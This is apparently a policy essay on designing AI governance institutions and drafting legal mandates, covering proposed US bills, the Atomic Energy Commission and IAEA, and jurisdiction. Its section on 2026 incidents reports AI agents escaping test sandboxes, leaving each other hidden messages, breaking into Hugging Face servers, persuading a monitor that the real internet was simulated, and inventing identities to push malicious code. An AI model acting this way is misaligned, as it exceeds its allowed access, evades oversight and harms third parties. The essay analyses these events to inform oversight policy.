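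**Joint research** can mean two different institutions. Ho and others want a well-funded project on AI safety, with access to companies' models. Miotti wants an international facility that would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Miotti's plan needs an enforcer to stop everyone else, and CERN offers no precedent for one. Hausenloy and Dennis point out that CERN's founding countries set it up because none of them could pursue advanced nuclear physics alone, and that it never prevented anyone from building another particle accelerator. Companies, by contrast, can already build frontier models without help. A safety project would be easier to start, although it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they can influence new models directly, and the models shared with it might leak.

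**Sharing benefits** may help an institution attract members. Stafford and Trager argue that countries far behind in AI could accept limits on their own development in return for access to the technology. They compare this to the bargain over civilian nuclear power. A founder who needs wide membership for an unpopular task, such as inspection, could offer the same exchange. But a body set up to spread useful AI may also spread dangerous capabilities, and if it withholds too much, poorer countries gain little from joining.

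The review is more useful for learning which institutions people have proposed than for judging which would work. Maas and Villalobos found most of the proposals vague about the features an institution would need. They also covered only new international bodies, so the list could miss roles that make sense inside one country.

### The 2026 agent incidents

In 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had entered or tried to enter outside systems during tests. These incidents are useful for comparing the roles because we can tell fairly precisely who knew what, and when.

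In the best-known case, agents at OpenAI were working on 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and many agents looked for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they had found ways to leave each other messages in an internal software service and to reach the internet through it. In July they broke into Hugging Face and ran code on 41 servers there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own.

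The causes differed. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws to get out of a closed environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which a misunderstanding between the company and a contractor had left the test machines online, although the models had been told they had no internet access. In AISI's incident, it had given its agents internet access on purpose. A rule against connecting test machines to the internet would have covered the Anthropic and AISI incidents, but by itself it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents.

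#### Before the tests

A coordinator could have been useful early and at little cost. It could have brought AI companies, contractors and public testers together to agree on a checklist: confirm that the environment is closed, tell the agent which systems are off limits, and watch the tests as they run. Anthropic and AISI both later listed failures of this kind. One contractor had built all the tests in which Anthropic found incidents, so even an agreement among contractors might have prevented several of those incidents. However, nobody would have been required to follow the checklist.

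A policy developer could have turned it into a binding rule with a deadline for reporting incidents, but the timing would have been difficult. The earliest incident Anthropic has found dates from January 2026. For the rule to be in force by then, a policy developer working at the pace of the AI Act would have had to finish a proposal by about September 2022. Some of the measures would still have helped. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

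A joint research body could have worked on problems that a checklist can't solve. When Anthropic tested a new type of monitor on its own incidents, the monitor missed the most worrying one because it accepted the agent's reasoning that the real internet was a simulation. Better monitors and securely closed test facilities would benefit every company, so companies have good reason to share the cost. A benefit-sharing body could have given smaller organisations defensive tools and training, since some of the victims did not notice the intrusions themselves.

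#### While only the company knew

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The staff who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this was. They rebuilt the software service, and within days the agents found a new way out.

No outside institution could have done much during these six weeks unless OpenAI had told it what was happening. An analyser would have had no data. An investigator with a right to internal documents would have had no particular reason to ask for the relevant ones, and the AI Office did not gain its powers until 2 August. A duty to report unexplained internet access by an agent could have changed this, but only if the people who noticed the access had realised they had to report it.

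Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company traced the intrusion to its agents the next day. An emergency body could have passed the technical details to AI companies straight away and asked them to check their tests. This would have gained at most three days, but during that time the agents were also moving through OpenAI's internal network.

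#### After the first disclosure

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records, stopped all its hacking tests, and found three incidents, the oldest from April. It began notifying the victims on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected anything, and three days later it was still trying to contact the third. An emergency body with up-to-date contacts might have reached them faster. National computer security teams already do some of this work. For example, ThaiCERT said in a 31 July notice, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), that the agents had affected more outside organisations than OpenAI first reported.

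Anthropic searched voluntarily. A coordinator could have asked every AI company to do the same and suggested a common method. That would have been valuable because searches can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the January incident, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation group. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

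AISI's incident shows that an analyser can be very useful but can also create risk. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre later that day. AISI later published its findings, including its own mistakes.

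AISI had access to models from two companies, so it could compare them under the same conditions, which neither company could easily do alone. But it had no system designed to monitor the exercise live, and the agents had been active since 25 July. After this incident, founders who follow Stix's advice to run their own tests should also budget for containing them.

The companies' accounts support her warning about dependence on suppliers of information. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, which had apparently mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. It withdrew much of this explanation in September, after its researchers found that the models tended to dismiss strong evidence that the internet was real and were reckless in pursuing their task. An analyser that relied on the July account would have passed on a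 mistaken diagnosis. METR has since obtained access to Anthropic's records and staff, but its contract initially runs for only eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it.

#### When investigators and enforcers arrive

An investigator does not depend on such agreements. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, but *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted gaps in what the company had disclosed. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Office can use its legal powers to ask for the records that matter most here, such as those showing who at OpenAI knew about the internet access in May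 and why nobody stopped the tests.

In early December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. An enforcer that waits for a complete investigation would have done nothing to contain the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped the affected tests themselves in July. An enforcer could still punish any breach of the rules and order lasting changes, so that safer testing no longer depends on each company's goodwill.

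Even that is uncertain, because the AI Act exempts research and the agents broke out during tests. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies at all. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If a court disagrees, the AI Office will be unable to impose a fine and will have no clear basis for ordering changes. A policy developer will then have to propose an amendment that covers internal testing, which would apply only to later incidents.

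## Turning a purpose into legal powers

The dispute over whether the AI Act covers a company's internal tests shows that a clear purpose still needs the right wording. A drafter turns a purpose into rules an institution can act on by writing five clauses, which set out what the rules apply to (the object), what brings a particular case within them (the trigger), what the company must then do (the duty), what the institution may do (the power), and how the company can challenge it (the appeal).

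A very short mandate for an AI agency might require any company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power to report serious incidents within three days. The agency could demand records and fine companies that fail to report, and those companies could contest the fines in court. If the drafter wrote "sells" instead of "trains", the agency would have no authority over models that companies keep for their own use, although its purpose would be the same.

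In 2026 the US government began to influence model releases without a text of this kind. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, sees this as government approval of frontier models in practice. In August several senators asked the administration what legal authority it would rely on to restrict models and which officials would decide. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) lists seven bodies that might have a role, including the Commerce Department and the National Security Council.

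### Three bills before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three texts that would answer the senators' questions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the oldest, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with four cosponsors, seven weeks after publishing a much longer discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. On 2 December, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act the next day.

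*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table shows where they differ, using the July version of the FRONTIER Act for its trigger and reporting duties.

| Clause | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
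|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Frontier models and the companies that develop them | Advanced models | Frontier models, including those in internal use |
| Trigger | Computing power, then the company's revenue and spending | A planned release | Deployment inside or outside the company |
| Duty | Publish risk reports, report incidents and, for the largest companies, use licensed private verifiers | Obtain approval, with private verifiers doing the checking | Meet federal safety standards and admit government evaluators |
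| Power | Block dangerous models | Withhold approval | Block release, issue emergency halts and limit the pace of development |

### Object and trigger

A law can regulate models, companies, uses or computing power. Rules about models suit testing, because a tester needs something definite to test. But companies update their models often, so the drafter has to define when an update counts as a new model. The July FRONTIER Act covered "substantially modified" models as well as new ones, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so someone has to decide which modifications are substantial.

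Rules about companies suit duties that don't belong to any one model, such as keeping test machines secure. Rules about uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, let a drafter fit the rule to the harm. But they work poorly for general-purpose models, whose suppliers may not know what their customers do with them. Computing power is the easiest of the four to count, since it depends on chips and data centres. It is also the least closely tied to harm, because the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

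All three bills regulate models, but their rules start at different points in a model's life. The MONITOR Act centres on a licence to release a model, which does not by itself govern how a company tests the model beforehand. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during tests. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test a model before the company deploys it, even internally, and they would already be on site if something went wrong. The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), refers to "development and deployment" in its official title and would have required large companies to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally.

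The trigger then determines which cases are covered. As of July, the FRONTIER Act covered companies that train models using 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and added duties as a company's revenue and spending rose. A tiered trigger spares small companies the cost of rules written for large ones, although a small company can still build something dangerous. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June discussion draft excluded any company with gross revenue of $50 million or less.

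Definitions can matter as much as thresholds. The same analysis compares the June draft with existing state laws, which count deaths, injuries or damage as a catastrophic risk only if they arise from a single incident. The draft dropped that condition, so a thousand small thefts by one model could have counted together. Its definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so it would have covered near misses. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, which looks like a mistake after the summer's incidents.

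A mandate also needs a trigger for each serious power, meaning the evidence the institution must have before using it. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress in the autumn with an unusually precise trigger for blocking a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control.

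With a precise test, officials know what they have to prove and companies know what to avoid, but this one is hard to meet. The Hugging Face break-in involved a cyberattack and a loss of control, yet it is doubtful that anyone could have shown an imminent risk on that scale. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe a looser test for their emergency power, a "serious and immediate danger", in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Officials could act sooner under that wording, but companies would have more room to argue that the officials had acted wrongly.

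### Duties, and who checks them

A law can require a company to report information or to meet a standard. The July FRONTIER Act relied mostly on reporting. A company would publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risks, with trade secrets and security details removed, and would report critical safety incidents to the regulator. Trahan's revised version still contains no binding federal safety standards. A company that truthfully reported a serious risk would therefore have met its reporting duty, and the government's main remaining option would be to block the model.

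The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for evaluating models, limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so a victim such as Hugging Face would not have to wait for the regulator to act.

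Some duties exist only to make a power usable. An order to halt a model achieves little if the company cannot carry it out, for example because copies of the model are running in places the company doesn't control. In July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that deals only with this problem. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

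Somebody has to check that companies perform their duties. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers two main routes, testing by CAISI and testing by government-licensed private verifiers, and finds the government route simpler because everyone already understands the roles. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private verifiers, arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Competing verifiers may well invent tests faster than one office would. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier companies, so a government team could be both quicker and more independent than a private industry starting from nothing.

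The argument for private verifiers is stronger where there are hundreds of companies to check, as in financial auditing. With only five companies, a verifier that loses one client may lose a fifth of its market. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule would stop a company from buying a particular finding, but a verifier would still want the company to hire it again.

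### The ladder of powers

An institution's powers can be roughly ordered by strength, from asking a question to keeping a model off the market. Suppose an agency suspects that a company is testing hacking agents on machines connected to the internet.

An agency that can only request information can ask how the machines are set up, but the company can refuse or answer in part. If the agency can compel an answer, it can set a deadline and punish a late or false reply, but it still receives only the documents it knew to ask for. A right to enter and inspect helps with this, because inspectors can look at the machines, copy the logs and question the engineers. With a right to test, the agency can run the agents itself to see whether they get out. Testing requires access to the model, the agency's own engineers and a secure place to work.

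The powers described so far only let the agency gather information. To change what the company does, the agency can order it to disconnect the machines, fine it for having left them connected, or block the release of the model until the company has fixed the problem. The agency's powers run from least to most intrusive, but it need not use them in that order. In an emergency, it may have to block a release first and investigate afterwards. The powers also support each other, since a company has little reason to answer a compulsory request on time if nobody can fine it for being late.

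All three bills reach the top of the ladder, but they differ on the lower rungs. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, private verifiers would do much of the inspecting and testing, so the regulator would depend partly on what they chose to look at. In the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have monitored risk continuously but reported to CAISI as seldom as twice a year. Anthropic's draft has a better rule, which would require evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a standing right to inspect, because it would put the government's own people inside the companies.

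The SAFE AI Act's timetable creates a different weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Until then, the government would have its strongest power but few ways to find out when to use it. Requiring incident reports sooner would help, and would take much less preparation than a full set of safety standards.

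The July FRONTIER Act set fines at up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that withheld one required report for 90 days would have faced at most $90 million. A flat maximum deters a company less as it grows, whereas the EU's maximum rises with turnover. The bill also let state attorneys general opt in to enforce the penalties alongside the federal attorney general, which gave the rules some protection against a federal government reluctant to enforce them.

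### The appeal

An appeal clause determines who has to persuade a judge and what happens to the model in the meantime. Under the June draft, an attorney general who thought a model too dangerous would have had to ask a court to block it. Under the July bill, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the government could have suspended a model's development or deployment itself. The company would then have had to go to court to challenge the suspension. The MONITOR Act's licence goes further, because a company cannot release its model without approval, even if the regulator has done nothing.

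The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process, and American law already provides some by default. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets a company ask a federal court to set aside a final agency decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority. This would normally apply under any of the three bills. But ordinary litigation can take years, so a drafter who wants a faster answer has to name the court, set deadlines for it, and say whether the agency's decision stays in force during the case.

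There is a good argument for keeping a blocking order in force during a short appeal. A company that wins has lost some weeks of sales, but if it releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) during the appeal and then loses, nobody can recall the copies. This argument does not justify a long appeal, because a year's delay could ruin a small company that had done nothing wrong. A licensing law also needs a deadline for the regulator, or slow staff could keep a safe model off the market without ever making a decision the company could challenge.

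### Combining roles in one mandate

These bills would combine roles such as investigator and enforcer. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI would draft standards, test models against them and check companies, and the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to block a release. Stix ends her account of the roles by discussing such hybrids and how the roles might support each other.

The case for hybrids is mostly practical. Two agencies would compete for the few people who can test frontier models. Testers know which rules can be checked, so they can warn drafters against standards that nobody could measure. With one agency, a company hands over its documents once, and no second office has to wait for copies or argue over who is in charge.

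The argument against combining roles in one body is that one role can interfere with another. Engineers will report fewer of their mistakes to an office that fines companies, which is why the United States moved voluntary aviation reports to NASA. An agency that writes a rule may also be reluctant to report that the rule has failed. It is worse for one body to both promote and regulate an industry, and the best-known example is nuclear power.

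#### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run the American nuclear programme. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the commission the further jobs of encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from its dangers. The same five commissioners decided how to help the industry grow and whether each reactor was safe enough to build.

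A group of power companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. In 1956 the commission's safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The commission, which wanted the design to succeed, approved construction anyway and at first withheld the report. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody outside the plant came to harm.

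In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from the managers who ran its development programmes. This helped less than it might have because both groups still answered to the same commissioners and the development side kept control of safety research. In the late 1960s the development side gave a new type of reactor priority over studies the regulators wanted on emergency cooling in the plants companies were already building. At the commission's public hearings on its cooling rules in 1972 and 1973, some of its own experts testified that they doubted the rules.

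The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and a separate administration took over research and development. The change was motivated partly by worry about the conflict of interest and partly by the oil embargo of 1973, after which the government wanted a single agency for all energy research. The split did not change habits immediately, since the new regulator inherited the old regulatory staff. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the regulator worked.

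#### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Since 1957, the IAEA's statute has required it both to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve any military purpose. The agency runs aid projects in medicine, farming and power generation, and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

The statute provides for inspectors to have access at all times to all the places, data and people concerned with the material under inspection, but their rights in each state depend on the agreement it signs. Under the standard agreement of the early 1970s, a state without nuclear weapons declares its material, and inspectors routinely check it at agreed points. Iraq followed these procedures for its declared material while running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that the inspectors visited. They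 uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but North Korea refused such a request in 1993. The additional protocol of 1997 lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples, but only in states that accept it.

These failures came mainly from weak access. The IAEA's promotional work seems to have done less damage than the Atomic Energy Commission's did, probably because its inspectors make a different kind of decision. The agency does not license reactors, so none of its officials has to rule on whether a project the agency wants built is safe enough. Its inspectors check whether nuclear material is where the state says it is, which they can largely settle by measuring. A reactor that passes goes on producing electricity, so strict inspection does little to hinder the promotion of nuclear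 power.

The aid also gives states a reason to accept inspectors, and the agency's board can withdraw it. In 2007 the board suspended or cut back about 20 projects in Iran. For stronger measures the board has to refer a state to the UN Security Council, so the agency does not itself impose them on governments it hopes to work with. Some tension remains, because every state the agency helps to build a nuclear industry gains skills that could also help it build a weapon.

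The two cases suggest, though they cannot prove, that combining two purposes in one institution becomes dangerous when the same people have to make a decision on which those purposes conflict. Writing test standards and running tests rarely create such a conflict, but deciding whether to block a model might if the decision belongs to the Commerce Secretary, whose department also promotes American business. A drafter who has to accept that arrangement could at least include two protections that the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers lacked: a requirement that CAISI publish its finding before the Secretary decides, and a budget for its safety research that the promotional side cannot redirect.

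### Three drafting faults

**A duty without a power** to enforce it is the easiest fault to miss, because the text looks strict. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a blueprint that would require companies to submit models for evaluation before release. The evaluator could not block a model, and a company could release it once a deadline had passed. The institute concluded that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The signs of this fault are that companies file late or incomplete information without consequences, and that the agency finishes evaluations after models are already in use. The drafter can fix it by pausing the deadline until the company has supplied everything the evaluator needs, and by penalizing early release.

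Officials tend to hesitate or improvise when a law gives them a power without specifying what triggers it. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published in November, makes this criticism of recent proposals in California and Congress. It asks what evidence would set off an emergency shutdown, who could order one, and whether anyone has ever tested the procedure. Officials who don't know what evidence is enough may wait for certainty or negotiate with each company separately, as appears to have happened with the launch of GPT-5.6. Companies then can't tell what the government will ask for next, and courts have no standard for judging whether it asked for too much. Drafters can check for this problem before enactment by giving the draft and the record of a real incident to the officials who would use the power, and asking them on which day they could have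 acted.

**A threshold that technology overtakes** can fail in two ways. As computing power gets cheaper, more companies exceed a fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations, and the agency has to review many ordinary models. Better training methods also let companies build dangerous models below the threshold. If such methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take a quarter of that in two years. Signs of these failures are a register that grows much faster than staff can review it, or incident reports about models that were never registered.

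Jacobs says that the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes". Legislators can make a computing threshold adaptable by letting the agency change it by regulation, within limits and after public consultation. They can also add a second criterion, such as a model's results on a test of hacking ability, so that the law still covers a small but dangerous model. Test results are harder to verify than computing power, and a company may not know them until it has trained the model. It would therefore make sense to keep the computing threshold as an early warning and use the tests to decide which models need the strictest duties.

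## Setting whom the rules reach

An agency can use a computing threshold to define which models its rules cover, but its authority over a company on another continent depends on jurisdiction. The agency's founders have to settle jurisdiction separately from membership. UNESCO, for example, has more than 190 member states but no power over any AI company. New York's new AI office belongs to a single US state, yet it will supervise companies based in California from January 2027.

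To claim authority over a company, a government needs some fact that ties the company or its models to the government's territory. The main candidates are where the company has its seat, where it trains its models, where the chips and data centres it uses are located, where it sells its models or people use them, and where the models do harm.

### Five hooks

A government has the most power over companies headquartered in its territory. It can search their offices, question their staff and freeze their accounts without help from abroad. But most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, so nearly every other government would reach very few of them with rules that cover only companies headquartered there. Companies can also move, as Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, did when it left China for Singapore in 2025. Moving would be much harder for a company with thousands of engineers,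 but it could still run a risky project through a foreign subsidiary.

Rules tied to the place of training take effect while a regulator can still influence how a company builds its model. But they don't cover models that companies train elsewhere and bring in, and training is fairly easy to move. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train models in rented data centres, on American chips that export rules kept out of China.

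The data centres themselves are harder to move. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests that countries license every data centre above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would have to account for the chips they buy and refuse computing power to unlicensed AI companies. A company might split a training run among several small centres to stay below the limit, so operators would also have to report customers who train frontier models. Licensing data centres misses models that are already trained, since many of them run on ordinary servers. A country with no chip industry and no large data centres can't use this approach.

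Countries that have customers but no frontier companies usually base their rules on where a model is sold or used. Such a rule applies to any company that wants access to the market, wherever it has its offices. It doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own use, and it often takes effect only when the model is nearly finished. A company can also avoid the rule by staying out of the market, and it loses little by doing so if the market is small.

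A rule based on where harm occurs reaches furthest, because it covers companies that never sold anything in the country, including those whose AI agents break into a computer there. But the regulator has to wait until the harm is done, and then has to collect any fine. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI a total of about €90 million for putting photographs of their countries' residents into its face-recognition database. The American company, which has no office in the EU, rejected their authority, and the regulators struggled to make it pay.

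However the drafter defines whom the rules reach, the rules will probably exclude military use. The AI Act excludes systems that companies supply only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports comparable exclusions across its sample. Governments often regulate these uses through unpublished rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether any rules exist.

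### The AI Act's territorial scope

The AI Act's reach depends mainly on links to the EU market. The Act covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, as well as companies anywhere that supply the EU market or whose systems produce output used in the EU. For example, a bank in Spain might send loan applications to a contractor in India that scores them with an AI system. The Act applies to the contractor because the bank uses the scores in the EU, even though the contractor has sold no AI system there.

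A general-purpose model provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market, unless the model is open-source and below the Act's top risk category. The representative must keep the documents that the AI Office may ask for. This gives the Office a contact in the EU, but no right to search the company's premises abroad. The Office's main leverage over a foreign company is its power to restrict sales.

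A condition on sale can also cover how a model was trained. The Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to its recitals, the explanatory part of the text, this applies wherever the training took place. The EU can therefore refuse to admit a model because of what the company did at a data centre in Texas, even though it has no jurisdiction over the data centre itself.

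### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe without a treaty. Either companies follow the EU's rules everywhere because making one product costs less than making two, or other governments copy the rules. The first route depends on the EU market being too large to abandon and on separate European and foreign versions being expensive to make. *International AI Institutions* lists relying on such spillovers as an alternative to founding an international body, and also mentions possible "California" and "Beijing" effects.

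AI offers some evidence for the effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. They could hardly confine their compliance work to Europe, because a company that tests a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the AI Office sells the same model in Japan. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, reaches foreign companies in much the same way as the EU's. It covers those whose AI affects Korean users and requires the larger ones to appoint a local representative, although its maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000.

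Other evidence suggests that companies can split their products. Meta refused to sign the code, and its 2024 licence for the image-reading Llama 3.2 models gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. An earlier dispute over privacy law had a mixed result. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority, and restored it four weeks later with an age check for Italians. It also gave users everywhere a setting to keep their chats out of training, but it might have done so without the order.

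The effect is therefore likely to be stronger for duties that concern the model itself, such as testing and documentation, than for duties that concern its use, such as warning labels, which a company can switch on country by country. The EU's delays also weaken the effect, since companies and governments don't have much reason to copy a rule that legislators have just postponed. A founder in a smaller market should expect an even weaker effect. A country of ten million people that copied the AI Act's territorial scope would have the same legal claim over foreign companies, but they could leave without losing much revenue.

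### Certifying states and leaving companies to them

Several governments can pool their markets to make leaving more expensive. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme would do this in four steps through an International AI Organization.

1. A group of governments founds the organisation and agrees on minimum standards for how a country should regulate AI.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and applies them to its own companies, for instance by licensing large training runs, AI companies and data centres.
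3. The organisation audits the governments. It checks whether a country has adopted the rules and whether its regulator is able to enforce them, and then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

The organisation leaves national regulators to oversee companies, partly to protect secrets. International staff who inspected the most advanced companies would probably learn techniques that rival states want. Some risk of leaks remains, because even setting a sensible computing threshold may require knowing how efficient the best training methods have become. Countries too small to run a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, but would still impose any penalties themselves.

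The scheme borrows from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' laws against money laundering and publicly lists the countries with weak ones, reported that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell as a result. They also note that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, and 23 in 2019, despite an enormous rise in passengers. Better aircraft must explain part of the decline. Both cases make it plausible that countries will adopt common rules when their access to a market depends on it, but neither involves a technology that a few countries dominate.

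#### Is the trade threat credible?

If the United States did not join, members would have to give up American models to enforce the ban, which might hurt them more than the American companies. So the founding group needs to include either the leading AI producers or enough buyers that the producers cannot do without them.

The ban is also too broad. In 2023 it may have been possible to identify goods with AI in their supply chains, but companies now use AI to write software, design parts and answer customers, so a literal ban would stop nearly all trade with an uncertified country. No government is likely to do that to a large economy. A ban on only AI models and the services that run on them would be easier to verify and more credible, but it would put less pressure on the uncertified country.

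Aviation regulators use a milder sanction. The FAA assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines properly, and when a country fails, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. Mexico was restricted this way for more than two years, from 2021 to 2023, before it regained the top rating. An AI version might let existing models stay on sale but refuse new ones, so that members could apply it without cutting off their own hospitals and banks from models they already use.

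Trager and colleagues would strengthen the threat of trade restrictions by requiring each member to put them into its own law or lose its certificate. Governments would then need political will to avoid punishing a country that breaks the rules, whereas under most agreements they need it to impose the punishment. But governments would find such an agreement harder to launch, and if a major market left, others might follow until only a weaker version survived.

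Members would also need to be able to defend their restrictions under trade law. The WTO may ask whether a restriction serves an important public interest, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that restrictions based on agreed international standards would probably pass if they reduced the risk in practice. A very broad ban would be harder to defend on the last question than a narrow one.

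Withholding chip exports is a more credible threat in the short run, because few companies can make the most advanced chips and a government that withholds them keeps its own access to AI. The threat weakens as the excluded country learns to make its own chips.

A credible threat would also create a fairness problem. Stix warns that a large bloc can push countries into joining an effort that does not suit them, because they would otherwise be complete outsiders. The scheme is meant to apply that kind of pressure, which is a good reason to settle the standards with the affected countries before the trade restrictions begin.

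### California and New York

American states have used their own large markets in a similar way. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. The amended version closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework and follow it.

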